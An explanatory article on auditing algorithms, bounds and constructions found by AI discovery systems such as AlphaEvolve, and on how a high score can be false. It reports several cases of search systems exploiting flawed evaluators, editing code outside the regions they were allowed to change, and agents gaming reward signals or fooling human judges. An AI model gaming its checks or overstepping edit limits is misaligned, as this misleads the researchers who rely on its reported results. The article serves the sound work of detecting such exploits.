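# Auditing AI-discovered algorithms, bounds and constructions for exploited evaluators

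## How AI discovery systems work and why a high score can be false

An AI discovery system searches for new algorithms, numerical bounds, mathematical constructions or proofs by generating many candidates and keeping those with the highest scores. The evaluator is the program, simulator, model or person that assigns the scores. Such systems have broken long-standing records in mathematics and improved software that runs Google's data centres. They have also produced false results when a candidate scored well because of a mistake in the evaluator that nobody noticed at the time. Auditing a result means finding out whether the announced claim holds, using evidence other than the score that selected it.

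### The discovery loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025 and several open-source projects have since imitated, shows the usual design. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that the user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts the system may change, and an evaluator, which is usually a Python function that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, adds a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from their code and scores. A large language model replies with an edit to the parent. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the new program and stores it with its score. AlphaEvolve picks high-scoring programs as parents more often, so later edits mostly start from their code.

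Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain the idea with the problem of drawing as many links as possible among 50 points so that no three points form a triangle and no four form a closed loop. The evaluator runs a candidate program, counts the links in the network it produces and subtracts a penalty for any triangle or four-point loop. In practice, they mostly had AlphaEvolve write search procedures instead of networks. Each procedure gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored on the best network it finds. A run may need only thousands of calls to the language model, but each call can set off a search through millions of networks.

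The reliability of a result therefore depends on the evaluator, which the user has to write. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the language models, the database and the prompt builder, while the customer designs the evaluator. Designing it is hard even for specialists. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that steered the system toward valid solutions.

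### Five things that can be wrong with an announced result

An evaluator exploit is a candidate that earns its score from a flaw in the evaluator instead of from the property claimed in the announcement. Suppose the evaluator for the 50-point problem counts the entries in a list of links without removing duplicates. A program that lists one link twice gains a point without improving the network.

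A program overfits when it performs well on the cases used to select it and worse on others, even though nothing is wrong with the scoring code. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, to evolve rules for shrinking the working memory that a language model keeps about its prompt. The search rewarded one version only for the easy setting, where it had to discard 12% of that memory and scored 85.5. When it had to discard 25%, it scored about 20 points below existing methods, and at 83% it scored about 40 points below them.

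Honest errors are mistakes that the search did not reward, such as a wrong step in a handwritten proof or a slip in a table. They can go unnoticed for a long time. Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* recalls that LEDA, a library of algorithms, shipped with a faulty test for whether a network can be drawn flat without its links crossing, and that the fault was found only after years of intensive use. The bug behind an exploit usually starts as an honest error too, made by whoever wrote the evaluator. An exploit deserves a separate name because the search then favours candidates that trigger the bug.

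Fabrication means inventing or altering data, or the account of how a result was produced. It is the only one of the five faults that requires an intention to deceive.

When a system rediscovers a known result, the mathematics is still correct, but a claim that the result is new is false. AlphaEvolve reached the best known construction in about 75% of the cases that Novikov and colleagues tried, and they reported those as matches. A false claim can arise when nobody recognises the match. Georgiev and colleagues describe a construction AlphaEvolve found for the four-dimensional finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set containing a line in every direction. Except in one three-dimensional part, it agreed with a published construction up to trivial changes of variable, although nobody had explicitly given the system the paper containing it. According to Quanta Magazine's April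 2026 article *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, much of AI's earlier strength in mathematics appears to have come from resurfacing forgotten proofs in obscure references.

| Fault | Is the stated result true? | Does rerunning the original evaluator give the same score? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator exploit | No, or only in a weaker form | Yes |
| Overfitting | Only for cases like those used in selection | Yes, on the same cases |
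| Honest error | Often not, though some errors are repairable | Depends on where the mistake lies |
| Fabrication | Usually not | Usually not |
| Rediscovery | Yes, but it is not new | Yes |

The obvious first check is to rerun the authors' own code. This can expose fabrication and some honest errors, but an exploit will normally pass every rerun.

### Why an exploit needs no intent and can escape its authors

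In the same memory-shrinking project, two of four early runs reported scores of 95.6, the same as with no shrinking. The evolved rule was supposed to rank the entries in memory and keep the top few. An edit had removed the code that shortens the ranked list, so both programs kept every entry, and the evaluator didn't check the list's length. With that code restored, the two programs, which had tied at 95.6, scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 69.2 for an existing method called ChunkKV.

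A missing slice is an ordinary programming mistake, and this one survived because it raised the score. In a later run, the same mistake appeared in code outside the markers around the editable part. Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve neither enforced the markers nor mentioned them in its default prompt, so the language model had not been told that it should leave this code unchanged.

Older learning systems with no language ability behaved the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from researchers, including one about programs for the dungeon game NetHack that stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points and never pursued the game's goal. The programs had no information that anyone wanted something else. Human evaluators can be fooled in the same way. In another anecdote, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped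 an object, and the hand learned to look as if it had by hovering between the object and the camera.

Researchers can miss an exploit in good faith because they judge a candidate mainly by its score. The winning program may run to hundreds of lines, and Georgiev and colleagues concede that programs evolved as search procedures are not easy to interpret. A high score is also what the researchers were hoping for. Poudel and colleagues had a clue because 95.6 matched the theoretical ceiling, but an exploit worth three points would have looked like progress. The AlphaEvolve mathematicians ran into loopholes in their own evaluators. In 2025, the company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups for AI-written GPU kernels (small programs that each run one operation on a graphics processor) before outsiders found a flaw in its scoring code.

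### How selection magnifies rare flaws

If one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that inflates its score, someone who tries ten ideas by hand has about a 1% chance of triggering it. A search over 5,000 independent candidates has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 99.3%, and triggers it five times on average. Because the search keeps the highest score, one inflated score is enough to produce a false result.

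Candidates in a real run are not independent, because each descends from earlier ones. This can delay the first encounter with a bug if the search stays among programs far from it, but makes the problem worse once the bug is found. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. Poudel and colleagues lost a sound program this way in a run of 1,500 steps. Step 1,073 produced a legitimate rule that scored 90.7, close to their best design. By step 1,264, a program with the missing slice had reached 95.6, and the search did not keep the legitimate one.

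The difficulty of the problem matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose an evaluator accepts every correct candidate and one in 1,000 wrong ones. If a tenth of all candidates are correct, fewer than 1% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only one in 10,000 is correct, which is not a pessimistic figure for an open problem, about 91% of the candidates the same evaluator accepts are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a related result for language models solving mathematics problems: the expected share of false acceptances rises with the number of attempts needed to get the first accepted answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that repeated attempts cannot lower the rate at which an imperfect test passes wrong answers. When they penalized wrong answers on standard programming problems, the best number of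 attempts was often below ten.

Most evaluators return a number instead of a verdict, and there the effect takes a more general form:

score = true value + evaluator error

A candidate can score highest because it is good, because its error happens to be favorable, or both. Choosing the highest score therefore selects for error as well as value, even if the errors average zero over all candidates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and that each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best scorer among 5,000 candidates will score about 5.2 points above the average, but its true value will be only about 2.6 points above, because half of the lead is error. Hu and Tang (2026) give the general formula for bell-curve errors on fresh test cases in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The overstatement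 equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from error, multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores and by a factor that depends on the number of candidates. The factor is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, but only about 3.7 for 5,000.

If we add a bug that gives one candidate in 1,000 an extra 50 points, the winning score jumps above 50 and the winner's true lead drops below one point, because the winner now comes from the five or so candidates that hit the bug. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay named after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, works out when this happens. If very large errors are extremely rare, as on a bell curve, harder selection still yields real value. If large errors are common enough compared with large true values (a "heavy tail"), harder selection ends up no better than picking at random.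 Errors from software bugs look much more like the heavy tail, because they are zero for nearly every candidate and enormous for a few.

The essay assumes that error is independent of true value, but notes that this fails in practice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which treats the same question formally, uses such a dependence to explain why hard optimisation made results worse in earlier experiments even though very large errors were rare. The dependence probably harms discovery systems, because people test an evaluator on ordinary candidates and the system then searches for extraordinary ones.

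Hu and Tang also measured the winner's curse. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score overstated accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. This is overfitting, and the remedy is a held-out test, which uses cases the discovery system could not see or infer during the search. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unseen questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. A held-out test does not catch a bug in the scoring code, so the program that kept the whole memory would have scored about 95 on fresh questions too.

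Selection continues after the run, when people decide which results to announce. The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the four who tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". His own group published all its results. AlphaEvolve made small improvements on 23 problems, matched the best known result on 36, and fell short on the rest.

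### Four kinds of claim

How much an outsider can verify beyond the score depends on the kind of claim. Explicit objects are the easiest to check. For example, Novikov and colleagues announced a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous record was 49. The method amounts to a list of 48 terms and is correct exactly when those terms add up to a known array of 4,096 numbers, so anyone with the list can check it. A match proves that 48 multiplications are enough but doesn't settle whether 47 would be.

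Measured performance, such as a program's speed or a prediction rule's accuracy, can't be confirmed once and for all. The result holds for particular inputs on particular machines, and confidence in it grows only with further measurements under other conditions.

A formal proof is written in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, whose small core, the proof kernel, checks every step. People must still judge statement correspondence, which is whether the proposition the computer checked means what the published theorem says. Many proofs are never formalized. Georgiev and colleagues obtained a Lean proof for one of their simpler Kakeya constructions, but the four-dimensional argument was too hard for their tools, so they checked it by hand.

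Scores are least reliable for claims about the physical world, such as that a new material is stable, because the evaluator is a simulator or a trained model and only an experiment can decide whether the claim is true. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope for this reason. But not every odd-looking candidate is an exploit. Dharna and colleagues mention computer-designed physics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

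One announcement can mix these kinds. The 48-term list is an object, but a claim that it makes real software faster would be a measurement.

### Certificates and trusted checkers

A certificate is data that lets anyone check a claim without trusting how it was found. Computer scientists developed the idea for ordinary software long before language models. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that return each answer with a witness, which the user checks to confirm that the answer is right. In the 50-point problem, the list of links is its own certificate. A checker confirms, across all 1,225 pairs of points, that linked pairs have no neighbour in common and that other pairs have at most one. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) recommends checkers so simple that they are evidently correct, and notes that an error then goes unnoticed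 only if the main program fails and the checker misses the failure.

Claims that something is impossible can also have certificates, though these take more work. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that sorts any list of a given length, and proving that no shorter network exists means ruling out an immense number of alternatives. In *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), the search program recorded a derivation of the lower bound, and a much simpler, formally verified program then checked it. The search program is treated as an "untrusted oracle", so people need to inspect only the small remainder, called the trusted base.

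Recent discovery projects build in this separation. In *NeuralCert* (2026), one module finds a candidate, a second turns it into a certificate using rigorous arithmetic, and an independent verifier reads only the certificate. *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions* (2026) searches using quick, possibly biased scores, then recomputes every reported value exactly. All 81 of its constructions passed.

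The program that makes such a final decision is called a trusted checker. It is small, slow and exact, and it is kept out of the search, which matters as much as its exactness. If a bug makes the checker accept one false candidate in 1,000, then using it as the evaluator for 5,000 false candidates would almost certainly let at least one through. Used once, on a false finished result, it has a one in 1,000 chance of accepting it, provided that its bugs are unrelated to the evaluator's. A checker that shares the evaluator's code, or rounds numbers in the same way, will tend to pass the same false candidates that the evaluator wrongly accepted. The checker also becomes part of the search if researchers submit one finalist after another until something passes.

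## Checking constructions and numerical bounds

Anyone can check an explicit construction directly, but the evaluator that guides the search seldom checks it in full. It has to score thousands or millions of candidates, so it rounds numbers, accepts small violations and tests conditions at a limited number of points. Each shortcut can let an exploit through.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The first cause they list is a "leaky verifier", an evaluator that tests a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, at only finitely many points. They also list evaluators that relied on cheap language models. In a November 2025 blog post, *math discovery at scale*, Tao called AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the verification code.

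### Conditions tested only at sample points

Suppose a bound requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests candidates at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.3)(x − 0.4) passes because it is zero at 0.3 and 0.4 and positive at the other nine points. But at 0.35 it equals 0.05 × (−0.05) = −0.0025, so it breaks the condition and the bound does not follow. Few people would propose this function by accident, but a search that gains points by dipping below zero will tend to put its dips between the test points. A finer grid would catch this function, but a search could still find functions that dip below zero in the narrower gaps.

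Georgiev and colleagues encountered a version of this in a problem about networks. The task was to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a large network can have, given its share of all possible links. Razborov had already proved the answer, which is a curve made of arcs that bulge upward. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each plotted as a point on a graph of triangle share against link share. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave better scores for smaller areas under those lines. But a straight line between two points on an upward-bulging arc runs below the arc, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and its total was smaller than the area under the true curve.

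The researchers noticed because Razborov's theorem makes such an area impossible. On an open problem, they would have had no such theorem to check against, and the same score could have been mistaken for a record.

They fixed the evaluator so that it no longer guessed the curve's values between the points. The true curve never falls as the share of links rises, and its slope never exceeds 3. Each network therefore gives an upper bound on the curve, made up of a horizontal line to the left of its point and a line of slope 3 to the right. The new evaluator measured the area below all of these bounds, which can't be smaller than the true area. AlphaEvolve then converged on the right answer.

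The same repair works for any function with a known limit on its slope. For example, (x − 0.3)(x − 0.4) + 0.01 is positive everywhere, and between 0 and 1 its slope is never steeper than 1.3. If the checker tests every 0.01, each untested point lies within 0.005 of a tested one, so the function's values at the two points differ by at most 1.3 × 0.005 = 0.0065. The smallest tested value is 0.0075, so the 101 samples and the slope limit together prove that the function is at least 0.001 over the whole range. With tests only every 0.1, the possible difference grows to 0.065 and the argument fails.

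Interval arithmetic does this bookkeeping automatically. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so the true value stays between them. If x lies between 0.34 and 0.36, then x − 0.3 lies between 0.04 and 0.06, x − 0.4 lies between −0.06 and −0.04, and their product, the original function, lies between −0.0036 and −0.0016. This proves that the function is negative for every x in that range. The limits can be much wider than necessary, though. For x between 0 and 1, the same steps give limits of −0.28 and 0.42, although the function never drops below −0.0025. The usual remedy is to split the range into small pieces and calculate limits for each, which takes time.

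A third approach is to allow only candidates that a finite calculation can check completely. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function whose integrals the evaluator got wrong, earning "impossibly high scores". They never returned to this problem, but they say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, as they did in several related problems. This works because the quantity being scored compares a function with a shifted copy of itself. When the steps have equal width, this quantity changes linearly between one whole-step shift and the next, so its extremes occur at whole-step shifts and the evaluator needs to check only those.

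Sampling is sometimes harmless. One way to refute a conjecture by Schmeisser about polynomials is to find a single point, within the region that the polynomial's roots span, that is more than one unit from every critical point (a place where the slope is zero). The evaluator tried only a selection of points in that region, so it could have missed a counterexample, but skipping points could not create a false one. An auditor should therefore ask whether the claim is that something holds everywhere or that it happens somewhere, because sampling can let a false claim of the first kind pass but can only miss examples of the second.

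### Tolerances

Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so two circles that should just touch may seem to overlap slightly. Evaluators often accept such violations up to some limit, and a search for the highest score will use the full amount allowed.

In one example, 26 circles are packed in a square with sides of length 1, the score is the sum of the radii, and no overlap or wall violation exceeds 0.000001. Subtracting 0.000001 from every radius without moving the centres makes the packing valid, because it reduces the combined radius of any two circles by 0.000002 and pulls each circle back from the walls by 0.000001. The repair lowers the score by 26 × 0.000001 = 0.000026. A claimed improvement larger than this is still an improvement after the repair. A smaller one may come only from the tolerance, and the people claiming it still have to produce a packing with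 no violations.

They can check that packing without any rounding. Published coordinates are finite decimals, which are fractions, and two circles don't overlap as long as

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

The test uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a short program can run it on exact fractions for all 325 pairs among 26 circles.

Shrinking does not help when a problem requires exact equality. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner from which no four other corners are equally far away. To show that the answer is no, AlphaEvolve needed a polygon in which every corner has four others at exactly the same distance from it. According to *math discovery at scale*, the first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. This rewards degenerate polygons, because corners crowded into almost the same spot are at almost the same distance from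 everything else. The later evaluator fixed the polygon's width and divided the error by the square of its shortest side, so crowding made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then matched the earlier result of three equidistant corners but never reached four.

An approximate solution may also have no exact solution near it. A spherical design of degree t is a set of points on a sphere for which every polynomial of degree up to t has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set of points if an error formula, which equals zero only for a true design, gave a value below 10⁻⁸. They describe sets of 198 points for degree 19 and 234 points for degree 21 as improvements on the literature, but say that these are only high-precision candidates and leave the computer-assisted proof that a true design lies nearby to future work. A table of records that lists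 198 and 234 without that remark would wrongly present them as proven results.

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The coordinates it found left a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough for a simple mathematical result to guarantee that an exact arrangement exists.

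### Scoring that errs on the safe side

Exact arithmetic is slow, and not every problem suits it. For one question about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast but exploitable evaluator that used ordinary rounding and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. Another problem asks how often a set of points can lie on a set of lines. A point is either on a line or not, so rounding makes that test meaningless. They therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts. This restriction cannot produce a false answer, though it may hide a better one because some arrangements don't fit on such a grid.

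The same trade-off applies to any evaluator that rejects doubtful cases. In a search for sets of points that contain no large convex polygon, the evaluator gave a candidate a score of minus infinity if two of its points nearly coincided or three nearly lay on a line. Another search, for cylinders that all touch one another, could exploit numerical inaccuracies by making cylinders nearly parallel, so its evaluator required all contacts to lie within a cube with sides of length 100.

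A problem about moving furniture shows how much such caution can lower a reported figure. The task was to find the largest three-dimensional shape that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors that the researchers could not control, so they represented the shape by many small cells, moved it in tiny steps and counted only the cells that stayed inside the corridor throughout. This proved that the volume is at least 1.81, while their best estimate is 1.84. The two earlier candidates have estimated volumes of about 1.74 and 1.77, so the new shape appears to be larger even by the cautious figure.

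### What a valid construction proves

A checked construction proves a bound in one direction only. The arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. Other mathematicians have proved that it is at most 868, so any whole number from 593 to 868 remains possible. A single better arrangement would raise the lower bound, but lowering the upper bound requires an argument that covers all arrangements, and Georgiev and colleagues had no way to find strong arguments of that kind with AlphaEvolve.

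Lower and upper bounds sometimes meet. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill rectangular grids with zeros and as many ones as possible, such that no choice of three rows and three columns has ones at all nine crossings. For a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, a program can test all 219,450 choices. They found a valid grid with 116 ones, and because earlier work had ruled out 117, the exact answer is 116. They settled three of the 44 open cases they tried in this way and have only lower bounds for the other 41. They point out that many of these bounds may already be optimal, but in seven control cases where the exact answer was known, the search reached it only four times.

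A failed search proves even less. *RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) compared five search methods on a problem about points with whole-number coordinates in three-dimensional space. A set succeeds if it cannot be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point with whole-number coordinates. Successful sets of 10 points exist, but whether 11 are possible is an open question. Two of the methods found 11-point sets with only one such shared point. These sets fail because the definition allows none, although a graded score makes them look close to a solution. *RadonBench* therefore kept near misses separate from successes and re-checked every retained set with one reference evaluator. It found no successful 11-point set, and the paper states that this does not show that none exists.

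A search that falls short of expectations can expose a human error. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out as many pairs of constants as possible from a certain inequality, and they thought they knew which pairs would survive. AlphaEvolve ruled out fewer than they expected. When they looked at its polynomials, they realized that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions, that the roots must add up to zero. The search gave evidence but no proof that the extra pairs were valid. They conjectured two inequalities as a result, which Tang later proved.

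### From many cases to all cases

Many published claims cover every size n, but an evaluator can test only some sizes. For example, a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in each row and column of an n × n grid. The answer is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids whose size is a perfect square, and AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for those. On other sizes, one of these programs was optimal only some of the time.

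Testing larger cases doesn't always help. In another problem, the goal is to find a set of N numbers, modulo a prime, with few distinct sums and few distinct products. Known constructions get the larger of the two counts down to roughly N^1.5. For primes near one billion, AlphaEvolve produced sets that did slightly better, which looked like a new rate of growth. The researchers analysed the construction and concluded that the advantage came from N still being small, at about 31,600, and would become negligible as N grew.

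The available checks can vary a lot within a single project, as in work on the finite-field Kakeya problem, which is about small sets that contain a line in every direction. The coordinates are numbers modulo a prime p, and for any one prime a computer can determine whether a set qualifies. With p = 5 in three dimensions, it has to find a line in the set for each of 31 directions. The researchers wanted constructions that work for infinitely many primes, so they scored each program on its average result over many large primes and then looked for a proof.

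In three dimensions, Google's reasoning system Deep Think derived exact formulas for the sizes of AlphaEvolve's sets. One of them is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The formula gives 53 for p = 5, and counting the points in the published set also gives 53. The researchers made such comparisons for several primes. A mismatch would have exposed a wrong formula, whereas a match only adds confidence. Four matches would settle the matter if everyone already knew that the size is a cubic polynomial in p, but establishing that is most of the work. For full certainty in one case, they had another Google system, AlphaProof, turn the argument into a Lean proof.

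In four dimensions, the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand because they could use neither AlphaProof nor a comparison with the computed sizes. AlphaProof could not handle Deep Think's argument, which involved elliptic curves. The argument also gave the size only up to an error that grows like p^1.5, so there was no exact number to compare. They checked the five-dimensional proof by hand as well. The three results appear side by side in the same paper, and a reader deciding how far to trust each one has to look up how the mathematicians checked it.

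### A fast evaluator and a slow checker

In some proofs, one finite object establishes a result for every problem size. In *AI as a research partner* (2025), Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan call this "lifting" and apply it to MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division, or one too close to it, is intractable for large networks. Earlier researchers had proved that guaranteeing 98.83% of the best possible value is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody expects a fast method. This kind of proof uses a gadget, a small weighted network that translates pieces of a known hard problem into pieces of MAX-4-CUT. A better gadget improves the theorem for networks of every size without changing the rest of the proof.

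AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes, in which some links weigh up to 1,429 times as much as others. It lowers the threshold from 98.83% to 98.7%.

Checking such an object is simple but slow, because there are about 275 billion ways to divide 19 nodes into four groups. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), the research paper behind the announcement, reports that a brute-force evaluator slowed the search badly at just 11 nodes, even with three groups instead of four. The team therefore had AlphaEvolve improve the evaluator too. They scored each new version on its speed and on whether it gave correct answers for artificial networks drawn from 20 random models. The resulting evaluator was 10,000 times faster at 14 nodes. At 19 nodes, it was 10,000 times faster even than a brute-force program that the team had already accelerated. Part of the gain came from branch and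 bound, which skips whole families of divisions once it is clear that none of them can beat the best one found so far.

The fast evaluator was itself found by a search, and the team had tested its correctness only on examples. If it gave wrong answers for some unusual kind of gadget, the search for gadgets would have drifted toward that kind. Nagda and colleagues therefore ran the original brute-force program, which tries every case, on the final gadgets. A mistake in the fast evaluator could still make them miss a good gadget, but a false one would have to pass the brute-force check. Using the slow program was practical because it had to run only on the final gadgets.

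### A counterexample that fits in one post

The Jacobian counterexample of July 2026 needed none of this machinery. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that turn n numbers into n new numbers using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a rule measures how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the rule is reversible in the neighbourhood of every point, and the conjecture held that it must then have a polynomial inverse everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Fable to find this rule for three numbers x, y and z:

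f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can verify the counterexample by checking two facts. The first is that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, which follows from expanding the polynomials. The second is that the rule sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, xy is −3/2 and 1 + xy is −1/2, so f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A rule that sends different points to the same place has no inverse, so this one example refutes the conjecture, which is a claim about all polynomial rules. Every number is a fraction, so the check has no numerical tolerance to exploit.

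In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". But he estimated that about 1,300 coefficients had to cancel for the determinant to be constant, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

Others confirmed it by different methods almost immediately. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) proved both facts in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July. They also proved that counterexamples exist in every higher dimension. This extension is easy because one can add extra coordinates and leave them unchanged, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) shows.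 The two-dimensional conjecture is still open, and Ramos and colleagues state that they make no claim about it.

The Monash Lens article *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, named after the announcement on X, recalls that many people had claimed to prove the conjecture, including the noted mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, and that others found subtle errors each time. The article also says that outsiders did not yet have details of how Alpöge had prompted the model. The formulas are a complete certificate, so the counterexample could be verified without those details or an explanation of why it works. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that Speyer had explained the example geometrically by 23 July, within days of the announcement. The explanation made new counterexamples easier to find, and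 Gao used the resulting construction to work out five more explicit maps.

### The circle-packing records of 2026

Packings are nearly as easy to check. Packomania, a public database that Eckard Specht has run since 1998, lists the best known packings for many shapes and numbers of circles. In September 2026, *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander) reported ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles of any sizes into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The language model, Claude Fable 5.1, cost $27.72 to run.

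Sander's verification program shared no code with the packing programs. It allowed no circles to overlap or cross the walls, recomputed the sum of the radii, and shrank the circles slightly to remove rounding errors. But it also scored every candidate during the search, so it was not a trusted checker. Packomania provided the outside check, and Sander reports that it accepted all ten packings.

The size of the gains is also reassuring. For 101 circles, the total rose from 5.163845 to 5.289154. Allowing violations of up to 0.000001 could account for at most 0.000101 of this gain, less than a thousandth. Tolerance matters much more for small packings, where people compete over late decimal places. AlphaEvolve's packings of 26 and 32 circles set records in 2025. Georgiev and colleagues note that others soon refined them and that further gains depend largely on computing effort. Sander tried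 both sizes and only matched the existing records or came within 0.000001 of them.

The ten packings therefore look sound, but it is less clear how much credit the language model deserves for them. Sander's results show that the starting program had beaten all ten old records before the model suggested any changes. The model's changes then raised the total for all 12 sizes by about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98.

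The old records were also weak. A tiny extra circle always fits into some gap, so the best total for 102 circles must be higher than any total for 101. Yet the old records for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were lower than the one for 101. Anybody could have beaten those four by adding tiny circles to the old packing of 101.

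## Checking algorithms scored by running them

Anyone with the coordinates can check a packing, but a claim that a program is fast has no certificate, so someone has to run the program and time it. Rules for managing a cache are similarly hard to check, because the evaluator scores them by running them in a simulation.

The best documented cases involve GPU kernels. Many groups test their kernels on KernelBench, a Stanford University benchmark with 250 tasks. Each task is a program written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and the AI system has to write kernels that do the same calculation faster.

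### How a speed claim is measured

A typical evaluator first runs the PyTorch program and the new kernel on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. It accepts small differences, because two correct programs can round differently. It then runs the kernel a few times without timing it, since the first runs include one-off costs such as loading code. After this warm-up it times a series of further runs, takes an average and calculates

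speed-up = baseline time ÷ kernel time

where the baseline is usually PyTorch's own version.

GPU kernels are easy to mistime. The main processor hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so a timer that stops too early measures only the handover. Each handover also takes a fixed amount of time. If that is 10 microseconds, two kernels that run for 2 and 4 microseconds have measured times of 12 and 14, and a twofold difference shrinks to 17%. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, reports that dozens of the original tasks took only microseconds on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The lab changed the array sizes so that tasks would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One very simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

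Pauses between runs can also distort timings, because an idle GPU lowers its clock speed. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) report in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that their own timing loop paused between runs, which made a real speed-up look false and led them to retract it wrongly. *The FM Agent* (2025) raised KernelBench's warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and its timed runs from 10 to 128. Extra runs reduce random variation, but they do not correct a timer that stops too early.

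The choice of baseline can matter more than the timing. PyTorch runs a program step by step by default, but it can first compile the program into faster code. In February 2025 Sakana AI reported a kernel for layer normalisation, a common step in neural networks, that ran 7.84 times as fast as default PyTorch but only 0.69 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. To avoid relying on a weak baseline, Agarwal and colleagues compare each kernel with the fastest of three baselines.

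Even a sound measurement covers only one operation. The share of a program's running time that a faster kernel saves is

saving = operation's share of running time × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

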